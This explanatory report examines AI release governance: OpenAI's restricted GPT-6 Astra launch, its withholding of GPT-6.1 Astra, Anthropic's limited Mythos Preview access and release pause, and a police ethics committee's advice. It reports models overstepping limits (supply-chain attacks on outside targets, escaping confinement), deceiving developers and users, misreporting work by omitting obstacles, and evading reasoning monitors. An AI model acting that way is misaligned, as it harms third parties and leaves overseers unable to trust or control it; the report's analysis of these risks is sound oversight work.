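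Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. Members have to turn on extra account security to use Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI restricts access for high-risk entities and places. These checks matter because an attacker who took over a member's account would face far fewer refusals than an ordinary user. OpenAI included this kind of identity theft in its risk analysis.

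Much of the burden of the restrictions falls on defenders outside the programme. If a small software company suspected a flaw in its own product, Astra would usually refuse to demonstrate whether an attacker could use it, so the company would find it harder to decide what to fix first. A large security company with Daybreak Blue could find out. Smaller organisations might still get some of the benefit indirectly, because the programme's partners, which in August included IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, could build OpenAI's models into products for their customers.

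OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. ChatGPT users could sometimes review a paused task and let it continue, but a task running through a developer's own software would stop. OpenAI didn't publish how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate users, which a board would need to know to judge whether the restriction was worth the disruption.

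### The UK institute's simulated supply-chain attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got less reassuring results about Astra's behaviour. It gave the model difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra could try to solve the exercise, give up, or attack something outside it.

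Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It attempted supply-chain attacks, trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects that other people's software relied on. It sometimes invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, or made useful contributions first to win their trust. No real project was at risk, because other language models simulated every tool and every reply. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

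Astra often asked for permission before such actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be fake. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour and was running further experiments on the question. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use. But models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do, so this suspicion is not a dependable safeguard. In a separate evaluation, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

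On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than previous OpenAI models. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's decoy test, in which Astra did far better than Sol. Both tests put a model under pressure with a very difficult hacking exercise and offered it an improper way around it. The most likely explanation is that Astra had learned to leave the test's own infrastructure alone but had not reliably learned the wider rule of attacking only what it has permission to attack. A board that saw only one of these tests could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

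AISI had also seen real agents go out of bounds. In August, it described an exercise with seven models and 122 runs, in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Agents went beyond the intended range in 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. The instructions had named the permitted networks and several forbidden systems. Clear written limits cut Astra's rate thirtyfold in the simulation, but agents can still go beyond them.

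OpenAI published AISI's simulation results in the system card on release day, so it apparently had them when it approved Astra. It did not explain in the card why a 12% rate was acceptable, though the explicit instructions, the simulated setting and the extra monitoring could all be part of the justification.

### The December network test

AISI's later test measured whether the models could break into a network, not whether they were inclined to. After consulting the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Sol never broke in, but GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 12 attempts. The original Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

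Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect what the models can do in public use.

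The test supports OpenAI's rating, particularly the second condition, an attack from start to finish on a well-defended target. The restrictions were not in place during the test, so it doesn't show that they failed, but it does show how much depends on them. Someone who stole the model's weights or found a reliable way past the safeguards might be able to carry out a break-in like this for less than the price of a restaurant meal for two. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

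### Whether the restrictions dealt with both risks

The restricted release was well designed against misuse. OpenAI removed most of the harmful uses but kept the coding, writing and research that most ordinary users wanted, so it probably removed a much larger share of the harm than of the benefit. OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers, so it could tighten the limits after release if attackers found a way around them. The main weakness is that nobody outside the company knows how often the Daybreak checks fail.

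The restrictions did less to prevent misconduct by the model itself. They helped somewhat, because difficult hacking exercises had led agents to misbehave in the Hugging Face incident and in AISI's simulation, and ordinary users could rarely set Astra such work. But the testers and Daybreak members, who had the fullest access, could. OpenAI's own researchers also set models such tasks, often with safeguards off. In the coding simulation, Astra sometimes exceeded its authority during ordinary work that no cyber restriction would catch.

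For this risk, OpenAI depended on the model's training and on monitoring. The monitors run while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before they intervene. Through some developer interfaces, they can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the model. OpenAI also found that monitors that read a model's reasoning were less reliable for Astra than for its predecessor. Astra was also better at escaping confinement. In a test based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, it broke through 10 of 22 targets, while Sol broke through one. OpenAI says its security doesn't rest on that software alone, but a model that is better at escaping still needs stronger confinement.

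A veto was not the obvious choice, because Astra behaved better than Sol in most of the tests and Sol was already in public use. Blocking Astra would have left many people with the less well-behaved model. But Astra was also more capable, so a lower rate of misconduct does not guarantee less harm.

OpenAI could have released Astra under stricter limits. It could have kept long-running agents off interfaces where the monitors couldn't pause them. It could have required every security task to state which systems were out of bounds, which would have meant users writing an extra sentence or two. It could also have withheld the advanced cyber functions from everyone outside the company until AISI had finished its follow-up experiments. That would have delayed access for a few testers and defenders without holding up the rest of the release. OpenAI did give misconduct priority later in September,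 when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests.

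## GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld after alignment tests

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The new model wrote better and could finish more difficult tasks without human help, but OpenAI's researchers found that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond its instructions.

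### What OpenAI disclosed

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the story in The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed on deception and on "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within what the user has permitted. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It would also go ahead without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

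These faults are worse in combination. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its checks, and the agent switches the check off. If the agent admits this, the user can switch the check back on in a minute, but if it reports only that the program now passes, the user may not find out until the program breaks.

Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes her describing a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be useful for a job that runs overnight, but one that has learned to keep going will sometimes get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. NPR reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent, so the same change may have caused both the improvement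 and the fault.

OpenAI had recently seen what such faults could lead to. Kobie reports that, besides the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian healthcare statistics site and American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI published no alignment scores for GPT-6.1 Astra. It didn't name the tests, say how often the model misbehaved or explain what standard it had to meet. It had published more about the model's predecessor. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, included a score for staying within an authorised target. The system card also covered whether that model respected warnings, whether it was deceptive about coding work and how it behaved when a search tool was broken.

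The same results for GPT-6.1 Astra would show how serious the regression was. A model that misleads users in 2% of tasks, up from 1%, might need a few more weeks of training, while one that misleads them in 20% might need a different approach. Companies normally publish system cards when they release a model, so outsiders may learn less about models withheld for poor test results than about those released.

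### Who made the decision

OpenAI has not publicly identified who made the decision. Jain explained it, but under the company's Preparedness Framework the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could itself have halted the release, is also not public. Management may have consulted the committee, followed its ruling, told it afterwards or left it out.

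The simplest explanation is that researchers raised concerns and management agreed. If so, the case is good evidence that OpenAI's managers would listen to researchers shortly before a planned launch, but it doesn't show whether the committee would overrule managers who wanted to go ahead. If the committee did force the decision, this would be the clearest known use of its power, and OpenAI would have good reason to publicise it.

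It's also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra had passed the alignment evaluation that OpenAI uses to block unsafe models before staff work with them. If it had, later testing caught something that the evaluation missed. A board would want to know this, because the evaluation could also miss the next faulty model, and staff could then use it for weeks.

### Why restricting the model would have helped less

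The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra suited misuse, where the harm comes from particular people or requests, but GPT-6.1 Astra could exceed its instructions even when a verified customer gave it a harmless task.

Limiting the number of users would have reduced the benefit as much as the harm. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra drew about 630 serious flags per million tasks. If GPT-6.1 Astra's rate were twice that, admitting a tenth of the customers would cut the flags from about 1,260 to 126, but it would also cut the useful work by nine-tenths. Each remaining customer would face the same risk per task. As the worked example showed, a restriction that removes equal shares of harm and benefit is never the best option.

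OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer behind the model's own alignment. It could have relied more on monitoring, but it would have done so just as the model's alignment had become weaker.

Limiting what the model could do looks more promising than limiting who could use it. For example, OpenAI could have offered GPT-6.1 Astra as a writing assistant with no tools, so it couldn't run code, send messages or open websites. It would then have had few ways to exceed its authority, although its answers could still have included false claims that it had checked a fact. OpenAI could also have let programmers use it in a sealed environment with no network, where a person read the code in every change before accepting it, since the model's summary might be false.

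Another option was to require the user's approval before each action that affected an outside system. This works when such actions are rare. On a long task, users who see dozens of requests may start approving them without reading them, and the model can no longer work unattended.

None of these uses seems valuable enough to justify a separate launch. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra for writing and supervised coding. Much of what the new model added was the ability to work without supervision, which a careful restriction would have removed. Giving access to outside researchers studying the faults would have been more worthwhile. There is no public account of whether OpenAI considered any of these options. Withholding the model from ordinary customers was probably right.

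### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it tried to correct the safety failings, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). A base model is the product of the first large stage of training, and later training shapes much of its behavior. The plan to keep the base model suggests that OpenAI expected to correct the faults in those later stages.

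On 26 October OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of deception and of attacks on decoys. Terra has the same version number as the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't establish that it was a repaired version of that model.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the September announcement. OpenAI released it the same day in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for a user's "hardest projects". Those are the projects where an agent is most likely to meet obstacles and try to bypass them.

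OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out the same day, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that measure agents' work, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These findings compare it with GPT-6 Astra, not the withheld version, and don't list either of that version's faults as fixed.

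On scope, OpenAI seems to have brought the model back to roughly GPT-6 Astra's level. The honesty result is less reassuring, because leaving out a known obstacle is very close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that can't reach a customer database, skips the check that needed it and reports the job as finished has misled the user. The new card includes a test named "Blocker Deception", which was not among the alignment tests in GPT-6 Astra's card, so OpenAI was at least measuring something of this kind when it approved the release.

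GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its similar scores weaker evidence of good behaviour. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground even when scores hold steady, because as models improve, tests become more misleading and alignment gets harder. He already thought GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned", so matching it would not satisfy him. His point about tests is good even if one disagrees with that opinion.

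Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that early users were mostly unhappy. He says the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that "mission creep" is common. This is one commentator's impression and much weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it concerns the same sort of behaviour that OpenAI had said it would work on.

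OpenAI may have improved the model enough to meet the standard it applied in September, or it may have accepted a fault in November that it would have rejected two months earlier. Scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would largely settle which happened.

### Whether it was a veto or a delay

Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, and CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) also treated the decision as final, while NPR called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI rejected that version outright but customers got a more capable successor to GPT-6 Astra about two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October launch.

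The decision was closer to a delay than a veto. A veto binds management, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's managers couldn't have reversed the decision. OpenAI also planned to keep the base model, which shows that it thought it could fix the faults and didn't see them as a critical concern about the whole line of models.

OpenAI specified the delay poorly, though, because it said what was wrong but not what result would make a later version acceptable. If it had promised in September that the next version would be at least as honest as GPT-6 Astra on a named set of tests, the finding about omitted obstacles might have raised doubts in November about whether it had kept that promise. Without such a promise, management could decide for itself when the problem was solved.

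### Whether the announcement was publicity

Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI had cancelled the launch to attract attention from investors and the public. AI companies have benefited before when people thought their products were dangerously powerful. Kobie recalls that OpenAI held back an early GPT model in 2019, saying it was too dangerous. The timing in 2026 also invited suspicion. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump, while Altman was calling for the industry to slow down.

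But the decision left OpenAI without its new model at its conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's. Jackson also points to signs, which OpenAI would have known about beforehand, that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A company looking for easy publicity could have announced a restricted release and still had something to sell.

The faults were also unflattering, since few customers want an agent that conceals what it did or ignores the limits they set. A company that says its model is too powerful to release, by contrast, is partly boasting. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Journal had reported it. That is only weak evidence against a publicity motive, because Jain had given the Journal an interview.

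OpenAI may well have been sincere about the risk and also glad to look responsible in front of the president. It is harder to dismiss the suspicion that the model may have been commercially disappointing, which would have left OpenAI with less to lose by canceling it. Zeff's report that it was more capable than earlier models counts against this, but without published results outsiders can't tell how much more capable it was.

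### Whether a private company should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects that OpenAI was the one making it. He points out that the company had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also argues that any developer has a strong financial reason to have the best model on the market. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

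The November decision is a better example of the harm he fears than the September one, since a company needs nobody's permission to hold back its own product. In November, the same company judged a related model good enough by a standard it had never published, and no public authority in the United States had to agree. The European Commission can restrict a model, but it would normally do so only after release.

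OpenAI's researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a government regulator would probably have depended on them to do so. If reporting a fault could lead to months of official review, managers might discourage staff from searching thoroughly. Protecting employees who report problems would help, as would requiring companies to give the regulator test results for withheld models as well as released ones.

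Competition is the better reason for public control. Jackson warns that Anthropic might take advantage of OpenAI's delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have huge incentives to rush out models because they are behind. A developer that holds back a faulty model can lose customers to a rival with lower standards, and the public may be no safer. If every developer had to meet the same standard, the careful ones would lose less by waiting.

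## Claude Mythos Preview: access limited to selected organisations

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to sell it to the public, even though it considered the model its best behaved so far. Its main concern was misuse, whereas OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in widely used software with almost no human help, so Anthropic limited access to a group of more than 50 organisations for defensive work. Nine weeks later, it released a public model with similar abilities and new safeguards.

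### What the tests found

In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme. They included serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

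The flaws were new, so the model can't simply have remembered them from training. The total, however, is Anthropic's own count. Developers had already fixed the flaws in the three examples, so Anthropic could publish the details. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that the company wrote it before publishing the hash.

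In the model's system card, Anthropic rated other catastrophic risks as low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though with substantial uncertainty. It also concluded that the model did not reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research, defined as compressing two years of AI progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model.

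Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained by almost every available measure, yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company explained that the model was more capable, worked more independently and was better at getting around restrictions. For example, a model that oversteps half as often per task will still overstep twice as often in total if it handles four times as many tasks unsupervised. Mythos Preview sometimes took worrying actions to get past an obstacle, and in rare cases earlier versions had hidden what they did.

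Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed a significant safety risk with this model, but it said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. This admission may matter more to a board than the rating, because the rating depends on those processes.

The "very low" rating was also based on restricted access. Anthropic left the alignment risks from external use out of the assessment because so few outsiders could use the model. A board that later considered a wider release could not use the rating as evidence that the release was safe.

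### Why Anthropic refused a general release

Anthropic limited access mainly because the abilities that help a defender find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. It expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and thought some might not be committed to deploying them safely. It wanted defenders to repair important software first, so withholding the model from everyone would have defeated part of the purpose.

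Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them on an upcoming, less dangerous Opus model. That order was sensible because a gap in the safeguards would do less damage on a weaker model.

The condition was vague, though. Anthropic did not say how many attacks the safeguards had to stop, who would test them or how much legitimate work they could block. Outsiders therefore had no standard for judging the later decision to release a similar model.

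### Who received the model

Anthropic named eleven partners. Three sell cloud computing (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), and two specialise in security (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model, which they could use to scan their own systems and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

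The terms limited use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic expected partners to search for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure devices such as laptops, and carry out authorised attacks on systems to test them. It committed up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

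Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They didn't need the weights, so Anthropic could still withdraw access if a partner broke the terms.

None of these limits applied to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic released an early version for wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour alignment review. It held the review, its first of this kind, because it feared the model might damage internal systems. The review was clearly better than none, but a day is very little time to look for rare behaviour. By April, staff were using the model heavily for coding, producing data and other work, some of it with little human involvement.

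### The scaling policy and who applies it

Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect on 2 April, five days before the announcement. It has thresholds for four kinds of capability or use:

- giving people with basic technical training significant help to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
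- helping expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19
- having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams

Anthropic's main safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still limited access to the model because of that danger. This was a good use of judgement, since it made the decision stricter than the policy required. But the policy also gave no test for when the company could lift the restriction.

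For the risks the policy does cover, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the assessment. According to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, staff evaluate the model and gather internal feedback, and then the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, makes a determination.

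Under version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, the chief executive and that officer made the final decision together. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need either body's consent. The board had to approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic described the governance commitments in version 3 as similar.

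The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so people without a direct financial stake have a strong influence over who runs the company. Trustees who thought a launch was reckless could choose different directors, but probably only long after customers had the model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has explicit power to halt a release. Version 3.1 requires Anthropic to share its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public safety goals, with the board and the Trust, but this only keeps them informed.

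The restriction on Mythos Preview went beyond the policy, so we can't tell from the policy's procedure who imposed it. In its overview of the release decision, Anthropic attributed the choice to the company and named no person or committee. The board or the Trust may have taken part, but the overview contains no evidence that either could have stopped management from choosing a general release. In the terms used for OpenAI's decisions, this was a restricted release chosen by the company, not a veto.

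Version 3 also changed what Anthropic promised. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes the policy less useful to anyone inside the company who wants to stop a release, because they can no longer point to the old promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the same main sections.

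Whether Anthropic followed the policy with Mythos Preview is also disputed. The critique *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed its own deadline. Anthropic published the risk discussion on 7 April, but it said the same day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If that early use counts as deployment, the discussion was late. A board should define deployment in advance, because a restricted release often begins with private testing by customers and has no obvious launch day.

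### What defenders gained

The clearest benefit was that developers repaired flaws that had survived years of review. Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, a collection of links, includes an account of how Firefox's developers used the model, and notes that they dealt with more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. It also lists a report of a flaw in curl, a tool that many programs use to transfer data, and an account from the internet company Cloudflare.

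These successes made fixing flaws the likely bottleneck. A model can report a hundred flaws in a day, but someone still has to confirm each one, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. For open-source projects, that person may be a volunteer. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million it set aside for using the model. A programme meant to make software safer should measure how many flaws developers have fixed, because unfixed flaws leave software vulnerable and a stolen list of them would help attackers.

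Organisations outside the programme also benefited, because when a developer fixes a flaw in Linux or a browser, everyone who installs the update is safer. Giving access to the makers of common software was therefore an efficient way to protect many organisations. This access did much less for software that only one organisation uses. A hospital with its own booking system could install every update from the partners and still have a serious flaw in that system that nobody had looked for.

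### Whether a company should choose who can defend themselves

Access to Mythos Preview gave organisations a security advantage, and Anthropic decided which ones got it. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, so other banks might have had to wait while a competitor searched its own systems with a much better tool. All the named partners were based in the United States, although their software is used worldwide. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also sold access through their cloud services.

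Anthropic answered part of this objection in its announcement. It said that no single organisation could solve the problem and that open-source maintainers could apply for access. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It was also discussing the model with US officials, and suggested that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be the best place for such work.

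These are good answers to the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep the benefits for a few large customers, but they don't address how it selected who got access. Anthropic said the additional organisations built or maintained critical software, but didn't explain how it chose among the many that do, and the announcement offered no appeal to organisations it turned away. It could have published its criteria and let a few outside security experts review refusals without delaying the first partners.

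Wider access would have increased the risk of unauthorised use. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 organisations independently had a 1% chance of letting an unauthorised person use the model. The chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. With 500 organisations, it would be more than 99%. A company has good reason to start with a short list, but it should expect some misuse even then and be ready to detect it.

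By October 2026, Anthropic had replaced the original arrangement with a broader one, its expanded Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers, and security professionals can apply for the one that suits their work. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized Access tier. The program resembles OpenAI's tiered cyber access for defenders. It is fairer than the April arrangement because applicants no longer need an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

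### How similar abilities reached the public

On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model.

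This quick change made some people suspicious. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for cynics who think that Anthropic exaggerates the danger of its models as a form of marketing. Being known for a model too powerful to sell is certainly good publicity. But the two decisions are consistent if the new safeguards worked, because Anthropic had said in April that it would offer this class of model more widely once it had them. The flaws in OpenBSD and Linux were also real. However, outsiders had no test result showing how much the safeguards had improved in nine weeks.

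Critics soon objected that Anthropic's safeguards were quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5, and the company changed course within days, according to Fortune (2026). Users need to know when a safeguard affects an answer, even though an open refusal is more annoying. Otherwise, a programmer who asks for a security check could mistake a weakened reply for the model's best effort and conclude that the code is safe.

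The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days of its launch, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A timeline by The Next Web dates the shutdown to 12 June. Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards were adequate was therefore not final, but the order came only after the public had gained access. It would have been better for officials to raise any doubts about the safeguards before the launch.

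In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its own agents. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). It later released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. In their system card, it also acknowledged greater uncertainty because of the incidents. As with OpenAI's agents, limits on users would have done little to prevent them.

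### The pause on general releases in November

Anthropic later decided that its safeguards were not good enough for its newest models and paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pause and other steps the company had already taken in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, which also proposed new laws for advanced AI. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

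This is a delay with a stated condition, since releases can resume when the classifiers improve. It also shows why a board can't approve a safeguard once and rely on it for every later model. A classifier that stops 99% of dangerous requests may be good enough when each failure gives an attacker only a little help, but far too weak when one failure can produce a complete attack. As in April, Anthropic gave no figure for the standard, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether the classifiers met it or the company lowered it.

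Amodei also announced that pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his paragraph on the delay. It was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The delay is separate from the release pause, although Johnson's article treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

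| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | Main reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers are too weak | When they improve; no date given |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | Better alignment and protection of weights | January at the earliest |
| Waiting period, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | A first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve AI | 14 days after training |

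Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and so does much of the progress that would feed into the next model. Lifland thinks the group's estimate is slightly too low.

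The group expects the 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout a rapid acceleration in AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Both figures are medians from a very uncertain forecast.

The two views of the training delay concern different effects. Six weeks could take away a real part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Neither view accounts for the better security Anthropic said it wanted. If the company uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows AI progress by only a few days. If security is no better in January, the company will have lost time for very little. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer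 if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, but the company will judge that progress itself.

Amodei proposes that government should be able to block the commercial release, training or internal use of frontier models when they pose an unacceptable risk. It would have to follow a defined process that guards against secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees. He expects contested judgements and "many huge problems", but he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

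## The West Midlands Police ethics committee: a crime prediction model rejected

In July 2020, an ethics committee advised West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, to reject a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence. The committee had no power to stop the project. Most of its papers, minutes and advice are public, so outsiders can follow its reasoning much more closely than they can follow release decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic.

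### The committee and its scale of advice

The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who holds the chief constable to account. The commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) gives a typical membership of two data scientists, a human rights expert, a senior civil servant, four local residents, and representatives of a human rights group and a crime prevention organisation. The force and the commissioner's office also have a seat each, but neither representative can chair the committee.

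Members are unpaid. The commissioner and the chief constable receive the committee's advice, and the commissioner appoints almost all of its members with the chief constable's agreement. The two can jointly remove a member if they give written reasons.

Developers present a project, answer questions and leave the room. The committee then tries to agree on one of six kinds of advice, and any member can have a dissent recorded. At its meeting on 1 July 2020, the committee gave four of the six kinds, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2020).

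| Advice | Projects that received it on 1 July 2020 |
|---|---|
| A: approve | None |
| B: approve with minor amendments | A tool for finding cases of modern slavery |
| C: approve with major amendments | A map of "county lines" networks, which exploit people to move drugs around the country; a tool for identifying organised exploitation |
| D: reject | The Most Serious Violence model |
| E: ask for more information | Forecasts of knife crime, of violent crime and of mental health incidents |
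| F: continue or change course, for projects already in use | None |

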